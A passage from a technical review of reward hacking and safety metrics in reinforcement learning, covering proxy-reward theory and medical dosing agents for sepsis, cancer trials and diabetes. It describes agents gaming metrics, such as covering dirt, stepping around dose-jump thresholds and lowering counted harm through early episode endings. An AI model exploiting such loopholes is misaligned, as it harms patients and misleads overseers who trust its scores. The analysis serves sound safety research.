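The early changes help everyone. Cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 of the 100 units of resource, enough to raise revenue a good deal, but cutting it from 1 to 0 frees only one unit. Between the last two rows, the score therefore gains only 0.14, while the true value loses almost 2.

To see why the omitted attributes end at their floors, suppose the robot's final state leaves one of them above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the resource, which the robot could use to improve an attribute that the score includes. This would raise the score, so the robot had not reached its best state. The argument holds for any optimisation algorithm, however much the person values the omitted attribute.

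Whether this matters depends on how low the unmeasured attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state need not be bad. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4, the highest score would be 11.7 and the true value would be 19.7, just below the balanced state's 20.

Their second theorem gives the exact condition for a loss without limit. For every level of true value *u*, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. If this condition holds, then for any *u*, however low, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that optimising the score brings the true value down to *u* or below. If it fails, at least one incomplete score avoids unlimited loss. The condition tends to hold when each further unit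 of an attribute is worth less, or requires giving up more of the others, than the one before. The website example can't illustrate an unlimited loss because its resource constraint squares the attributes, so pushing one below zero uses up resource instead of freeing it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the score is a gain in true value. They concede that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for the designers to keep changing the score so that it always covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the true value gained per unit of resource. At the start, a unit of resource adds about seven times as much value through revenue as through diversity, so scoring revenue and engagement is the right choice. In the balanced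 state, all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop there. But to know they have reached it, they must observe well-being, which they left out of the score because it was hard to measure.

### How far this carries over to penalties and limits

A fixed penalty fits the model fairly well, because the reward minus the penalty is an incomplete score that improves with every reduction in the measured harm. The fit is imperfect because, in the model, giving up an omitted attribute always yields more of a scored one, whereas the dosing agent also had to use staff effort, which its score counted. At moderate penalty weights, the agent therefore stopped short of the maximum dose.

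Suppose the website's designers instead set a limit that requires engagement of at least 5, and have the system maximise revenue subject to it. The system has no reason to raise engagement above 5, so it keeps engagement there and puts everything left into revenue, which climbs to 8.7. Diversity and well-being still fall to zero, and the true value ends at 13.7, lower than when the score kept rewarding more engagement.

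How much omitted harm an agent causes under a limit therefore depends on its reward. The dosing agent's reward favoured small doses, which happened to protect the gut. If the hospital had instead rewarded the agent for high average blood pressure, it would have kept raising the dose long after meeting the limit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Preventing this would require designers to supply an impractical amount of information. They call an outcome catastrophic when it is worse than a threshold between two cases. In the first, an agent that knows nothing about the world does little good or harm, as when a robot with an untrained neural network falls over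 and lies there. In the second, an agent that understands the world thoroughly pursues an arbitrary goal and could do enormous damage.

They also prove that restricting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. A dosing agent that chooses among 25 combinations of drug and fluid is already restricted in this way, since it can do no worse than the worst sequence of those combinations. For such systems, the theorem is better read as a reason to limit the number of options than as a forecast.

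### Why almost any incomplete score can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption of a shared resource and ask when improving a proxy is certain to be safe. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

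If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot does not choose rooms at random, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. As a rough rule, they suggest that a designer can leave out details that together matter less than any one of the details included.

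Even the safer proxy fails if the robot can act at random, because it can then give a higher score to behavior that is worth less to the owner. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. They prove that, across all policies, including stochastic ones, this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Each reward function therefore points in some direction in the space of these frequencies.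 When two rewards point in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies can shift the frequencies slightly in any direction, so some pair of policies differs by exactly that change. The result also holds for only the policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a small problem. For these, Skalse and colleagues show that there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this finite-set result by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on a single line. The result is of little use in constrained problems, because getting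 the highest reward within a limit often requires a random policy.

Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward, but their theorem also applies to policies that stay within a limit. If one policy meets the limit with room to spare, so do all policies sufficiently close to it, and these are enough for the theorem to apply. Unless the reward ranks these policies exactly as the designers would, the agent can increase its reward and stay within the limit while making the true outcome worse.

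Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any reversal, including one that training would never come across, such as a dishwashing robot that could also solve climate change. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a trusted reference policy. The proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. By this test, an agent that exploits its safety metric has not hacked it if the agent still treats patients better than their doctors did.

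### Why the true reward rises before it falls

The website's true value rose from 16 to 20 before it fell. The same pattern can appear in reinforcement learning, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the same geometry of frequencies. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

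Suppose two numbers describe the policy of an agent that answers customers' questions: how often its answers are correct and how often they are brief. The proxy gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for a brief one. Customers also value a correct answer at 2 points, but brevity annoys them and subtracts half a point. At the start, 20 per cent of answers are correct and 20 per cent are brief.

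| Stage | Correct | Brief | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All answers correct | 100% | 60% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| End of training | 100% | 100% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Training raises correctness twice as fast as brevity because the proxy rewards it twice as much. Customers gain overall until every answer is correct. After that, training can raise the proxy only by making more answers brief, which lowers the true value.

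In general, the frequencies that policies can achieve form a shape with flat faces, because no frequency can go below zero and the rules of the environment link the frequencies to each other. Inside the shape, training moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path meets a face, it has to turn and follow that face, which may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the direction of the proxy, so the risk grows as training continues. The true reward is less likely to fall if the proxy is closer to it.

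A cost limit adds another flat face to this shape, since the expected cost is also a weighted sum of frequencies. An agent that reaches the cost limit then moves along that face towards higher reward, and a harm that the metric omits can grow as the agent moves.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and problems with random transitions. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to make proxies that were nearer to or further from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, so the effect doesn't need a carefully chosen example. But we can't infer from random rewards how often it occurs with safety metrics designed by people.

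They also derived a rule for stopping training early. The designers first estimate the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain for each unit of change in the policy drops below a threshold based on that angle. In the customer example, the gain falls from about 2.2 to 1 once every answer is correct, and the rule stops training there if the designers allowed for an angle of more than about 27 degrees (the actual angle is 41). In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of that reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the designers underestimate the angle, which is easy to do when they have forgotten a harm.

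### A cost that counts every exploit

A cost signal can completely close the gap between the proxy and true rewards if the designer knows every way to exploit the proxy. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small world in which this is possible. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells. It can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

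Osei defines a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends after 40 steps. Over a whole episode,

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}$$

where the proxy total is the rise in the sensor's count. The proof goes through everything that can happen to one unit of dirt:

| Fate of the dirt | Proxy | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
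| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equation holds in every row, so it holds for the sum over all four units. Subtracting the cost with weight λ gives

$$\text{proxy} - \lambda\,\text{cost} = \text{true} - (\lambda - 1)\,\text{cost}$$

With a weight of 1, the penalised score equals the true reward, although the agent never observes it. With a larger weight, the score is the true reward minus an extra penalty for exploits. If a designer instead caps each episode's cost at *K*, the true reward is never more than *K* below the proxy.

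Osei first trained an agent on the proxy alone, with a small shaping bonus to guide it towards the dirt. Its final policy covered two units of dirt and delivered none, for a true reward of 0. A second agent, trained with a penalty weight of 2, covered none and delivered two of the four units.

One of the two exploits remains in the second policy, which Osei describes as free of both. The reported proxy total is 3, the true reward 2 and the cost 1. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have picked up one unit that it never delivered, perhaps because it ran out of time. Osei blames the missing deliveries on inefficient movement near the edges of the grid.

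Besides the penalty, the second agent was given recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. No agent had the demonstrations without the penalty, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Osei trained and tested both agents on a single layout and makes no claim about others.

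The equation depends on a world simple enough for its designer to list every outcome. Osei warns that it may fail where one action can both help and harm the true objective. For example, a vasopressor dose raises blood pressure but also reduces blood flow to the gut.

### Harm to individuals under a good average

Even a metric that counts the right harm can hide who suffers it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Higher numbers are better.

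| Policy | Total outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery both times | 30 | 1/2 |
| Surgery first, then medication | 29 | 1/4 |

The harm rate is the share of decisions that leave a patient worse off than medication would have. An agent that maximises the total chooses surgery both times, which gains one extra point but doubles the number of times surgery harms someone. A limit on the average outcome that allowed any total of 29 or more wouldn't help, because both policies would satisfy it.

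Li and colleagues define harm by comparing two outcomes for the same patient, one under the chosen action *a* and one under a reference action *a′*, such as the milder treatment. In state *x*, the harm rate is the probability that the chosen action gives the worse result:

$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a') = \Pr\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big)$$

This rate can take the place of the cost in either a fixed penalty or a CMDP, and they describe both versions.

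Nobody can observe the harm rate directly, because each patient receives only one of the two treatments at a time. The rate depends on the correlation between a patient's two possible outcomes, which cannot be determined from data. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Surgery then harms 36 per cent of patients if the two outcomes are unrelated, 31 per cent if their correlation is 0.5, and no one if they are perfectly correlated. Trial results would be identical in all three cases. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed correlations.

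Li and colleagues tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with monthly records over five years and four possible drug combinations. Assuming no correlation, a policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27 per cent. Adding the harm penalty cut the harm rate to between 7 and 12 per cent, depending on the penalty's weight, but also lowered the outcome by 12 to 16 per cent, to between 5.1 and 5.3, though they call the outcomes comparable. The treatments in the original records had a worse outcome, at 3.3, and a higher harm rate, at 38 per cent. All of these figures are statistical estimates, since nobody treated any patients with the new policies.

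The harm rate also counts only losses relative to the reference treatment, which is medication in the four-patient example. Surgery had the higher total at the second step, so at least one patient must have done worse on medication than they would have with surgery, but the harm rate leaves out that loss. The rate also covers only the outcome the analysts chose to measure, so it leaves out any side effect that outcome doesn't include.

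### Meeting a limit by doing nothing

This one-sidedness is more serious when harm means being worse off than with no treatment. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) limit the probability that a policy treats someone whom the treatment makes worse off. Their motivating example is a treatment that helps 60 per cent of a group and harms the other 40 per cent by the same amount. Treating everyone improves the average outcome, but may be unacceptable to a doctor who has promised to do no harm.

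Their method treats each decision as a statistical test. The default assumption is that the treatment would harm this person, and the method recommends treatment only when data from an earlier experiment give enough evidence against that assumption. In a randomised experiment, this keeps the expected harm rate below the chosen limit even if the model that predicts outcomes is wrong. The version that aims for the greatest benefit prioritises people with the largest predicted benefit relative to their possible harm.

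Jin and Egami applied it to an experiment in which an AI chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. They counted the result as good if a person's belief afterwards was below 50, the cutoff the original experimenters used. They used a harm limit of 2.5 per cent and evaluated the policies on 667 people.

| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
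| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Learned policy | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

The learned policy keeps most of the benefit of treating everyone, and its estimated rate of 2.47 per cent is just under the limit of 2.5. The standard error is almost a full percentage point, so the estimate alone could not show that the true rate is below the limit. The case for the policy depends on the mathematical guarantee, and the estimate is deliberately pessimistic.

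In the same table, the policy of treating no one has a harm rate of zero. Harm here means doing worse than with no treatment, so an untreated person can't be harmed and the policy meets any limit. Someone who looked only at the harm rate would prefer this policy to the learned one, even though it produces 15 fewer good results per hundred people.

Jin and Egami avoid this because they also maximise the benefit, and doing nothing yields little benefit. This protection depends on the reward, so it weakens when the reward doesn't record what treatment achieves or when a heavy penalty outweighs the reward. The latter happened with the four-legged robot, which kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward. The cleaning robot's cost also leaves out harm from inaction, because it doesn't count dirt the robot never touches.

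A limit on the overall harm rate can also leave the harm concentrated in one group. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population and suffers all the harm, an overall rate of 2.5 per cent means a rate of 25 per cent within that group. Jin and Egami describe an extension that applies the limit to each group separately, using only earlier data from that group. The extension protects only the groups that someone has defined, and smaller groups provide less data for the test.

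### Discounting, event counts and early endings

The total cost also depends on when harm happens, what counts as one event and when counting stops. A policy can exploit each of these even if the metric measures the right harm.

Discounting gives less weight to later harm. For the hypotension agent, an allowance of 5 per cent of a 48-hour stay became a discounted limit of 1.9. If the patient's pressure is low only in the last three hours, the discounted total is 1.89, so the agent meets the limit even though the pressure was low for more than 6 per cent of the stay. A treatment that holds the pressure up at first and lets it fall later would look safer than it is.

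Discounting may also have weakened the penalty in Osei's gridworld. The agent earns 1 point immediately for picking up dirt and loses 2 points at the end of the episode if it is still carrying it. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a 2-point loss 14 or more steps away counts for less than 1 point now. Ignoring the small shaping bonus, picking up dirt early in a 40-step episode and never delivering it therefore scored better than leaving it alone, though delivering it would have scored better still. Osei doesn't discuss this, and it may not be why the last unit went undelivered, but an equation that holds for undiscounted totals may not hold for the discounted totals an agent learns from.

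A discount factor closer to 1 would reduce these distortions, but Karwowski and colleagues found that the fall in true reward was more severe for agents that give more weight to the future.

Event counts don't measure duration or severity. If each episode of low blood pressure adds 1 to the cost, ten five-minute dips add 10, while one episode that lasts all night adds 1. An agent could lower its cost by leaving a patient's pressure low instead of letting it recover and fall again. Counting each hour of low pressure fixes this but still treats a pressure of 64 mmHg like one of 40. Raising a patient from 40 to 60 then leaves the cost unchanged, while raising another from 64 to 66 lowers it by 1 per hour, so an agent with limited staff time would attend to the patient who needs it less. A cost that grows with how far pressure falls would remove that incentive, but the total would no longer translate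 into a simple rate that a doctor could question.

Cost stops accumulating when an episode ends, so an early death can lower the total. Suppose each hour of low blood pressure adds 1 to the cost, and a patient has low pressure for a tenth of the time. The total is 4.8 over 48 hours, but only 1.2 if the patient dies after 12 hours. Unless the reward or the cost also counts deaths, a policy under which more patients die early can appear safer. Transferring a patient to another ward has the same effect if recording stops when the patient leaves. Dividing the cost by the length of the stay removes the advantage of a short stay, but the patient who died still has the same rate as the one who survived, so the designers have to add a separate cost for death.

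Even a rule meant to enforce safety can create this gap. Osei suggests ending an episode as soon as the cost reaches its cap, but the cost of undelivered dirt is added only at the scheduled final step. With a cap of 1, a robot could pick up one unit of dirt, cover another and trigger the early ending while still carrying the first. The proxy total would be 2 and the recorded cost 1, which should guarantee a true reward of at least 1, but the robot would have delivered nothing. To keep the guarantee, the designer would have to add the cost of carried dirt whenever an episode ends and stop the robot before that cost could push the total over the cap.

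## Drug dosing: overtreatment and undertreatment in learned policies

If a safety metric counts only the harm from too much of a drug, or only the harm from too little, it should push doses towards the harm it leaves out. Studies of learned dosing policies for sepsis, cancer trials and diabetes give some evidence of this. The evidence is clearest when the metric penalizes harm from too much of the drug, which pushes doses down.

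### The AI Clinician, penalised for too much and too little

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but they don't agree on how much of each to give. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, an agent that learned from intensive care records to recommend one of 25 dose combinations of the two. It gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a 2021 survey by Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues.

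In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) measured how often the agent made plainly dangerous choices and then retrained it to make fewer. With clinicians' help, they defined four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. Two of the definitions include central venous pressure, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

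| Patient's condition | Unsafe treatment | Times the condition occurred | Doctors' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure of 55 or less, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| Arterial pressure of 75 or more, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

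The new reward subtracted 30 points for each decision that matched a hazard. Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy. The rewards for survival and death differ by 200 points, so, ignoring discounting, one penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point fall in the chance of survival.

Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices, the original policy 20,079 and the retrained policy 18,929. (The sum of the table's last column is 1,000 higher than the doctors' total, perhaps because some decisions match two hazards.) Retraining removed 1,150 unsafe choices, about 6 per cent of those the original policy made. One possible reason for the small effect is that the original AI Clinician sorted patients into 750 groups and chose one treatment for each group. If patients with pressures of 54 and 60 share a group,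 such a policy can't treat them differently.

The retrained policy also recommended low-dose vasopressors more often. Festor and colleagues think it may have been correcting low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated. The table supports this explanation, because 71 per cent of the doctors' unsafe choices were undertreatment. Since every hazard carried the same penalty, most of the penalised examples pushed the policy towards giving more treatment.

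This shift in treatment does not establish overtreatment. Festor and colleagues compared how often each policy chose each of the 25 combinations, but that comparison doesn't show whether the patients who received more drug needed it. The hazard counts don't show this either. A low dose of vasopressor for a patient with normal pressure matches none of the four hazards. Neither does a dose too small to help a patient whose pressure is below 55, because that hazard applies only when the patient receives no vasopressor.

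If the penalty caused overtreatment, it probably did so among less ill patients. Festor and colleagues found that doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, and suggest that the doctors tolerated it because these patients were otherwise fairly well. If the doctors were right, the penalty discouraged good decisions. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained in the data, and that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example after some brain haemorrhages.

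### Why 99.5 and 90 are not on the same scale

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5, the retrained policy at 90 and the doctors' policy at 0. The original policy's reward counts only survival, while the retrained policy's reward also subtracts 30 points for every unsafe choice, so the fall from 99.5 to 90 doesn't measure the penalty's effect on survival.

If the original policy makes about one unsafe choice for every three patients, its value under the new reward would also be about 90, with exactly the same patients surviving. The penalties alone could therefore account for some or all of the difference between the two estimates.

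Penalties can only lower a score, so if the estimate is right, the retrained policy is worth at least 90 under the original reward. Festor and colleagues can therefore fairly say that it still beats the doctors' unpenalised score. They also conclude that retraining improved safety while maintaining performance, but to show this they would need to score both policies with the original reward. There is also reason to be cautious about the estimates, since a score of 99.5 on a scale that ends at 100 would mean that almost every patient survives.

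### Penalising toxicity in phase I trials

A phase I cancer trial looks for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Doctors treat a small group, count the serious side effects and decide whether to raise the dose for the next group. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) trained an agent to make these decisions in simulated trials with 4 to 10 dose levels and up to 60 patients.

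After every three patients, the agent lowers, keeps or raises the dose, or stops the trial if even the lowest dose seems unsafe. At the end, a fixed statistical rule selects the maximum tolerated dose, the dose whose risk of serious toxicity is closest to a target of 25 or 30 per cent without exceeding it. The agent gains 1 point if the selection is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. In some training runs it also lost 0.05 points for each toxic event, so 40 toxic events lowered the score by 2 points, as much as a wrong selection instead of a right one.

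The ranges below cover two learning rates for the agent and four conventional trial designs.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 0.05 | Conventional designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose selected | 59.5–60.5% | 56.1–56.8% | 58.8–59.6% |
| Toxic events per trial | 9.1–9.8 | 6.5–7.0 | 8.2–8.4 |
| Patients given an unsafe dose | 32–36% | 18–19% | 27–29% |
| Trials stopped wrongly | 0.4–0.8% | 2.1–3.5% | 0.7–0.8% |
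| Patients treated below the maximum tolerated dose | 32–34% | 52% | 34–37% |

The penalty cut toxic events by between a quarter and a third and nearly halved the share of patients given an unsafe dose. It also lowered the share of correct answers by three or four percentage points. The last row shows a larger change. With the penalty, just over half of the patients received less than the maximum tolerated dose, which the trial was meant to find, up from about a third. That row is the remainder after subtracting the shares Yuan reports at and above that dose.

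These patients were undertreated according to the trial's target. The simulation can't show how much this harmed them, because it models the drug's side effects but not the cancer.

Wrongly stopped trials remained rare, but the penalty made them roughly three to nine times as common. The reward may explain this. Stopping wrongly loses 1 point, the same as naming the wrong dose, but it also avoids toxic events in later patients. Stopping therefore gives a higher expected reward when the agent would probably name the wrong dose anyway.

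The fall in toxicity is better established than the fall in accuracy. Yuan trained each version five times, and at one learning rate accuracy with the penalty ranged from 53.8 to 58.1 per cent, a spread as large as the average loss. Yuan presents the result as a tradeoff that designers can control, and recommends setting the penalty by an explicit safety or utility criterion, not by maximising total reward. With the toxicity penalty included, the cautious agents earned a higher total reward than the conventional designs, although they chose the correct dose less often.

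### Low blood sugar and the weight of its penalty

An invented example of an insulin agent shows how the penalty weight on low blood sugar should affect both low and high readings. The agent can choose a patient's average blood sugar but not how much it varies, and readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL. The agent loses 1 point for each reading above 180 mg/dL and *w* points for each reading below 70 mg/dL.

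At the best average *m*, a small shift in either direction would add as much cost on one side as it removes on the other. This gives

$$m = 125 + \frac{30^2}{110}\,\ln w$$

| Weight on low readings | Best average (mg/dL) | Readings below 70 | Readings above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 144 | 0.7% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 163 | 0.1% | 28.2% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduces the share of low readings by 2.6 percentage points and increases the share of high readings by about 8 points. Raising it from 10 to 100 reduces low readings by only another 0.6 points but increases high readings by almost 17 points.

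Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, found a similar pattern in a patient simulator. They compared an ordinary agent with two that had safety constraints. One used the Lagrangian method, and the other added penalties whenever a predicted next reading moved too quickly towards the edge of the safe range or beyond it. These are the results for one virtual adult over three days:

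| | Ordinary agent | Lagrangian agent | Agent with predictive penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average blood sugar (mg/dL) | 126 | 138 | 139 |
| Time below 70 | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Time from 70 to 180 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Time above 180 | 4.7% | 10.8% | 10.2% |

Time in range hardly changed, and almost all the time with low blood sugar became time with high blood sugar. This may well be a good tradeoff, since a few hours of low blood sugar can be more dangerous than a few hours of high blood sugar. But reporting only the time below 70 would hide the increase in high blood sugar.

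The study doesn't isolate a single metric, because both constrained agents also had a constraint on high blood sugar. Adding a constraint on the opposite harm doesn't help much, though, if training fails to enforce it. The Lagrangian agent's constraints allowed blood sugar to be below 90 mg/dL for at most 5 per cent of the time and above 140 for at most 20 per cent, and also limited the insulin still active in the body. With this patient, the agent met the limit on low readings, at 4.3 per cent, but blood sugar was above 140 for 45 per cent of the time, more than twice the limit.

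Baldisseri and colleagues also tested the agents on ten virtual adults. Average time below 90 fell from 15.6 per cent with the ordinary agent to 7.5 per cent with the Lagrangian agent and 3.6 per cent with the other constrained agent. Time above 140, calculated by subtracting the reported shares from 100, rose from about 42 per cent to 54 and 56 per cent. The adults spent the most time between 90 and 140 with the ordinary agent, so the constraints didn't improve overall control in this group.

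High readings can also become more common for reasons unrelated to a penalty on low readings. Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues (2024), in *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems*, tested a system that had to detect meals for itself in 68 virtual adults. Time above 180 mg/dL was 26.7 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for a standard system that received estimates of the carbohydrate in each meal. Time below 70 mg/dL was also higher, at 0.9 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent. One would expect both to increase when a controller has less information, whereas a heavier penalty on low readings should reduce time below 70 and increase time above 180, so reporting both helps to tell these causes apart.

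A policy can recommend a lower dose than clinicians gave without undertreating the patient. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called GLUCOSE that recommended less insulin than clinicians when blood sugar was below 180 mg/dL and more when it was above 200. In the tenth of cases where they disagreed most, blood sugar averaged 142 mg/dL, and clinicians gave 5.9 units where GLUCOSE recommended 1.8.

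Desman and colleagues then asked two senior endocrinologists, who knew how each patient's blood sugar had later changed, to choose doses for some of the patients. In ten patients from the hospital database used for training, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.9 units on average, and the treating clinicians' doses differed by 1.97. In ten patients from other hospitals, the averages were closer, at 1.90 units for GLUCOSE and 2.24 for the clinicians. With so few patients, this is modest evidence that GLUCOSE's doses were better. But the endocrinologists' judgement of what patients needed didn't depend on the reward, and the sepsis retraining had no such independent comparison.

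### Low doses for the sickest patients

Riachi and colleagues describe an early sepsis agent that Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues trained in 2017. Its reward penalised a high or rising SOFA score, a clinical measure of organ failure. The agent recommended lower doses of both fluids and vasopressors for the most severely ill patients. Raghu and colleagues suggested that this happened because the records contained too few severe cases.

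Omer Gottesman and colleagues later gave a fuller explanation. Doctors treat severe sepsis aggressively, so the severely ill patients in the records received high doses and still had poor SOFA scores. The records did not show what happens when such patients go untreated.

Suppose severely ill patients on high doses score −5 on average, because of their illness, and moderately ill patients on low doses score −1. The records contain no severely ill patients on low doses, so the neural network has to estimate their score. If it estimates −3, based partly on the moderately ill patients' scores, the low dose looks better than the high one for severely ill patients, even if their true score on it would be −9.

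This is undertreatment, but it isn't strictly specification gaming. The low dose would have scored badly on the agent's own reward, and the agent chose it because it misestimated that reward. Changing the penalty weight would not supply the missing cases. In 2018, Raghu and colleagues kept a similar reward but made smaller updates during training, so that the policy stayed close to what doctors had done.

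### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

A dose that is reasonable in itself can be dangerous if it changes too abruptly from the previous one. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, acts within minutes. Stopping it suddenly can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden large increase can raise blood pressure too far or disturb the heart's rhythm.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020), Jia, Burden and colleagues adapted an earlier agent by Raghu and colleagues, whose reward covered organ failure, lactate and survival but not abrupt dose changes. They searched the records of 2,160 patients for the largest possible jump, between no vasopressor and the highest dose level. Such a jump occurred in 2.6 per cent of patients under the doctors' treatment and in 35 per cent under the agent's recommendations.

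Jia and colleagues gave the agent information about how the vasopressor dose had changed and added a penalty for jumps in the dose during training.

| | Doctors | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the largest jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified agent jumped far less often, though still three times as often as the doctors. It also recommended vasopressors less often, which was closer to what the doctors did. This doesn't show whether any patient received too little.

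Jia and colleagues put the penalty in the neural network's loss function, not in the reward, so these estimates should be on the same scale, unlike the 99.5 and 90 for the AI Clinician. The modified agent lost about three-quarters of the original agent's estimated advantage over the doctors. Avoiding jumps in dose could really have made its treatment less effective. But the estimated reward didn't include the harm from jumps, so it may have overstated the original agent's advantage.

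The penalty also had a gap, because it applied only to dose changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Reaching the highest dose level is a change of 0.786 from zero but only 0.746 from the lowest non-zero level. An agent could therefore avoid the penalty by giving a small dose first and the highest dose at the next step, and neither step would appear in the table. Jia and colleagues describe the modified agent's doses as much smoother overall, which suggests that it didn't do this often.

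It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. As printed, the penalty depends only on which dose the network ranks first. A tiny adjustment to the network almost never changes that ranking, so the penalty would give ordinary gradient training no information about which way to adjust. If the code follows the formula, the added information about dose changes may account for most of the effect.

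### What MedGym's sepsis cost can't see

Wang and colleagues built the main environment in *MedGym* for sepsis. Its safety cost is the number of these conditions that are true: lactate is at least 4 mmol/L, oxygen saturation is at most 88 per cent, or the vasopressor dose has reached a set maximum. Although all three count equally, they treat lactate as the main one and use it to report safety.

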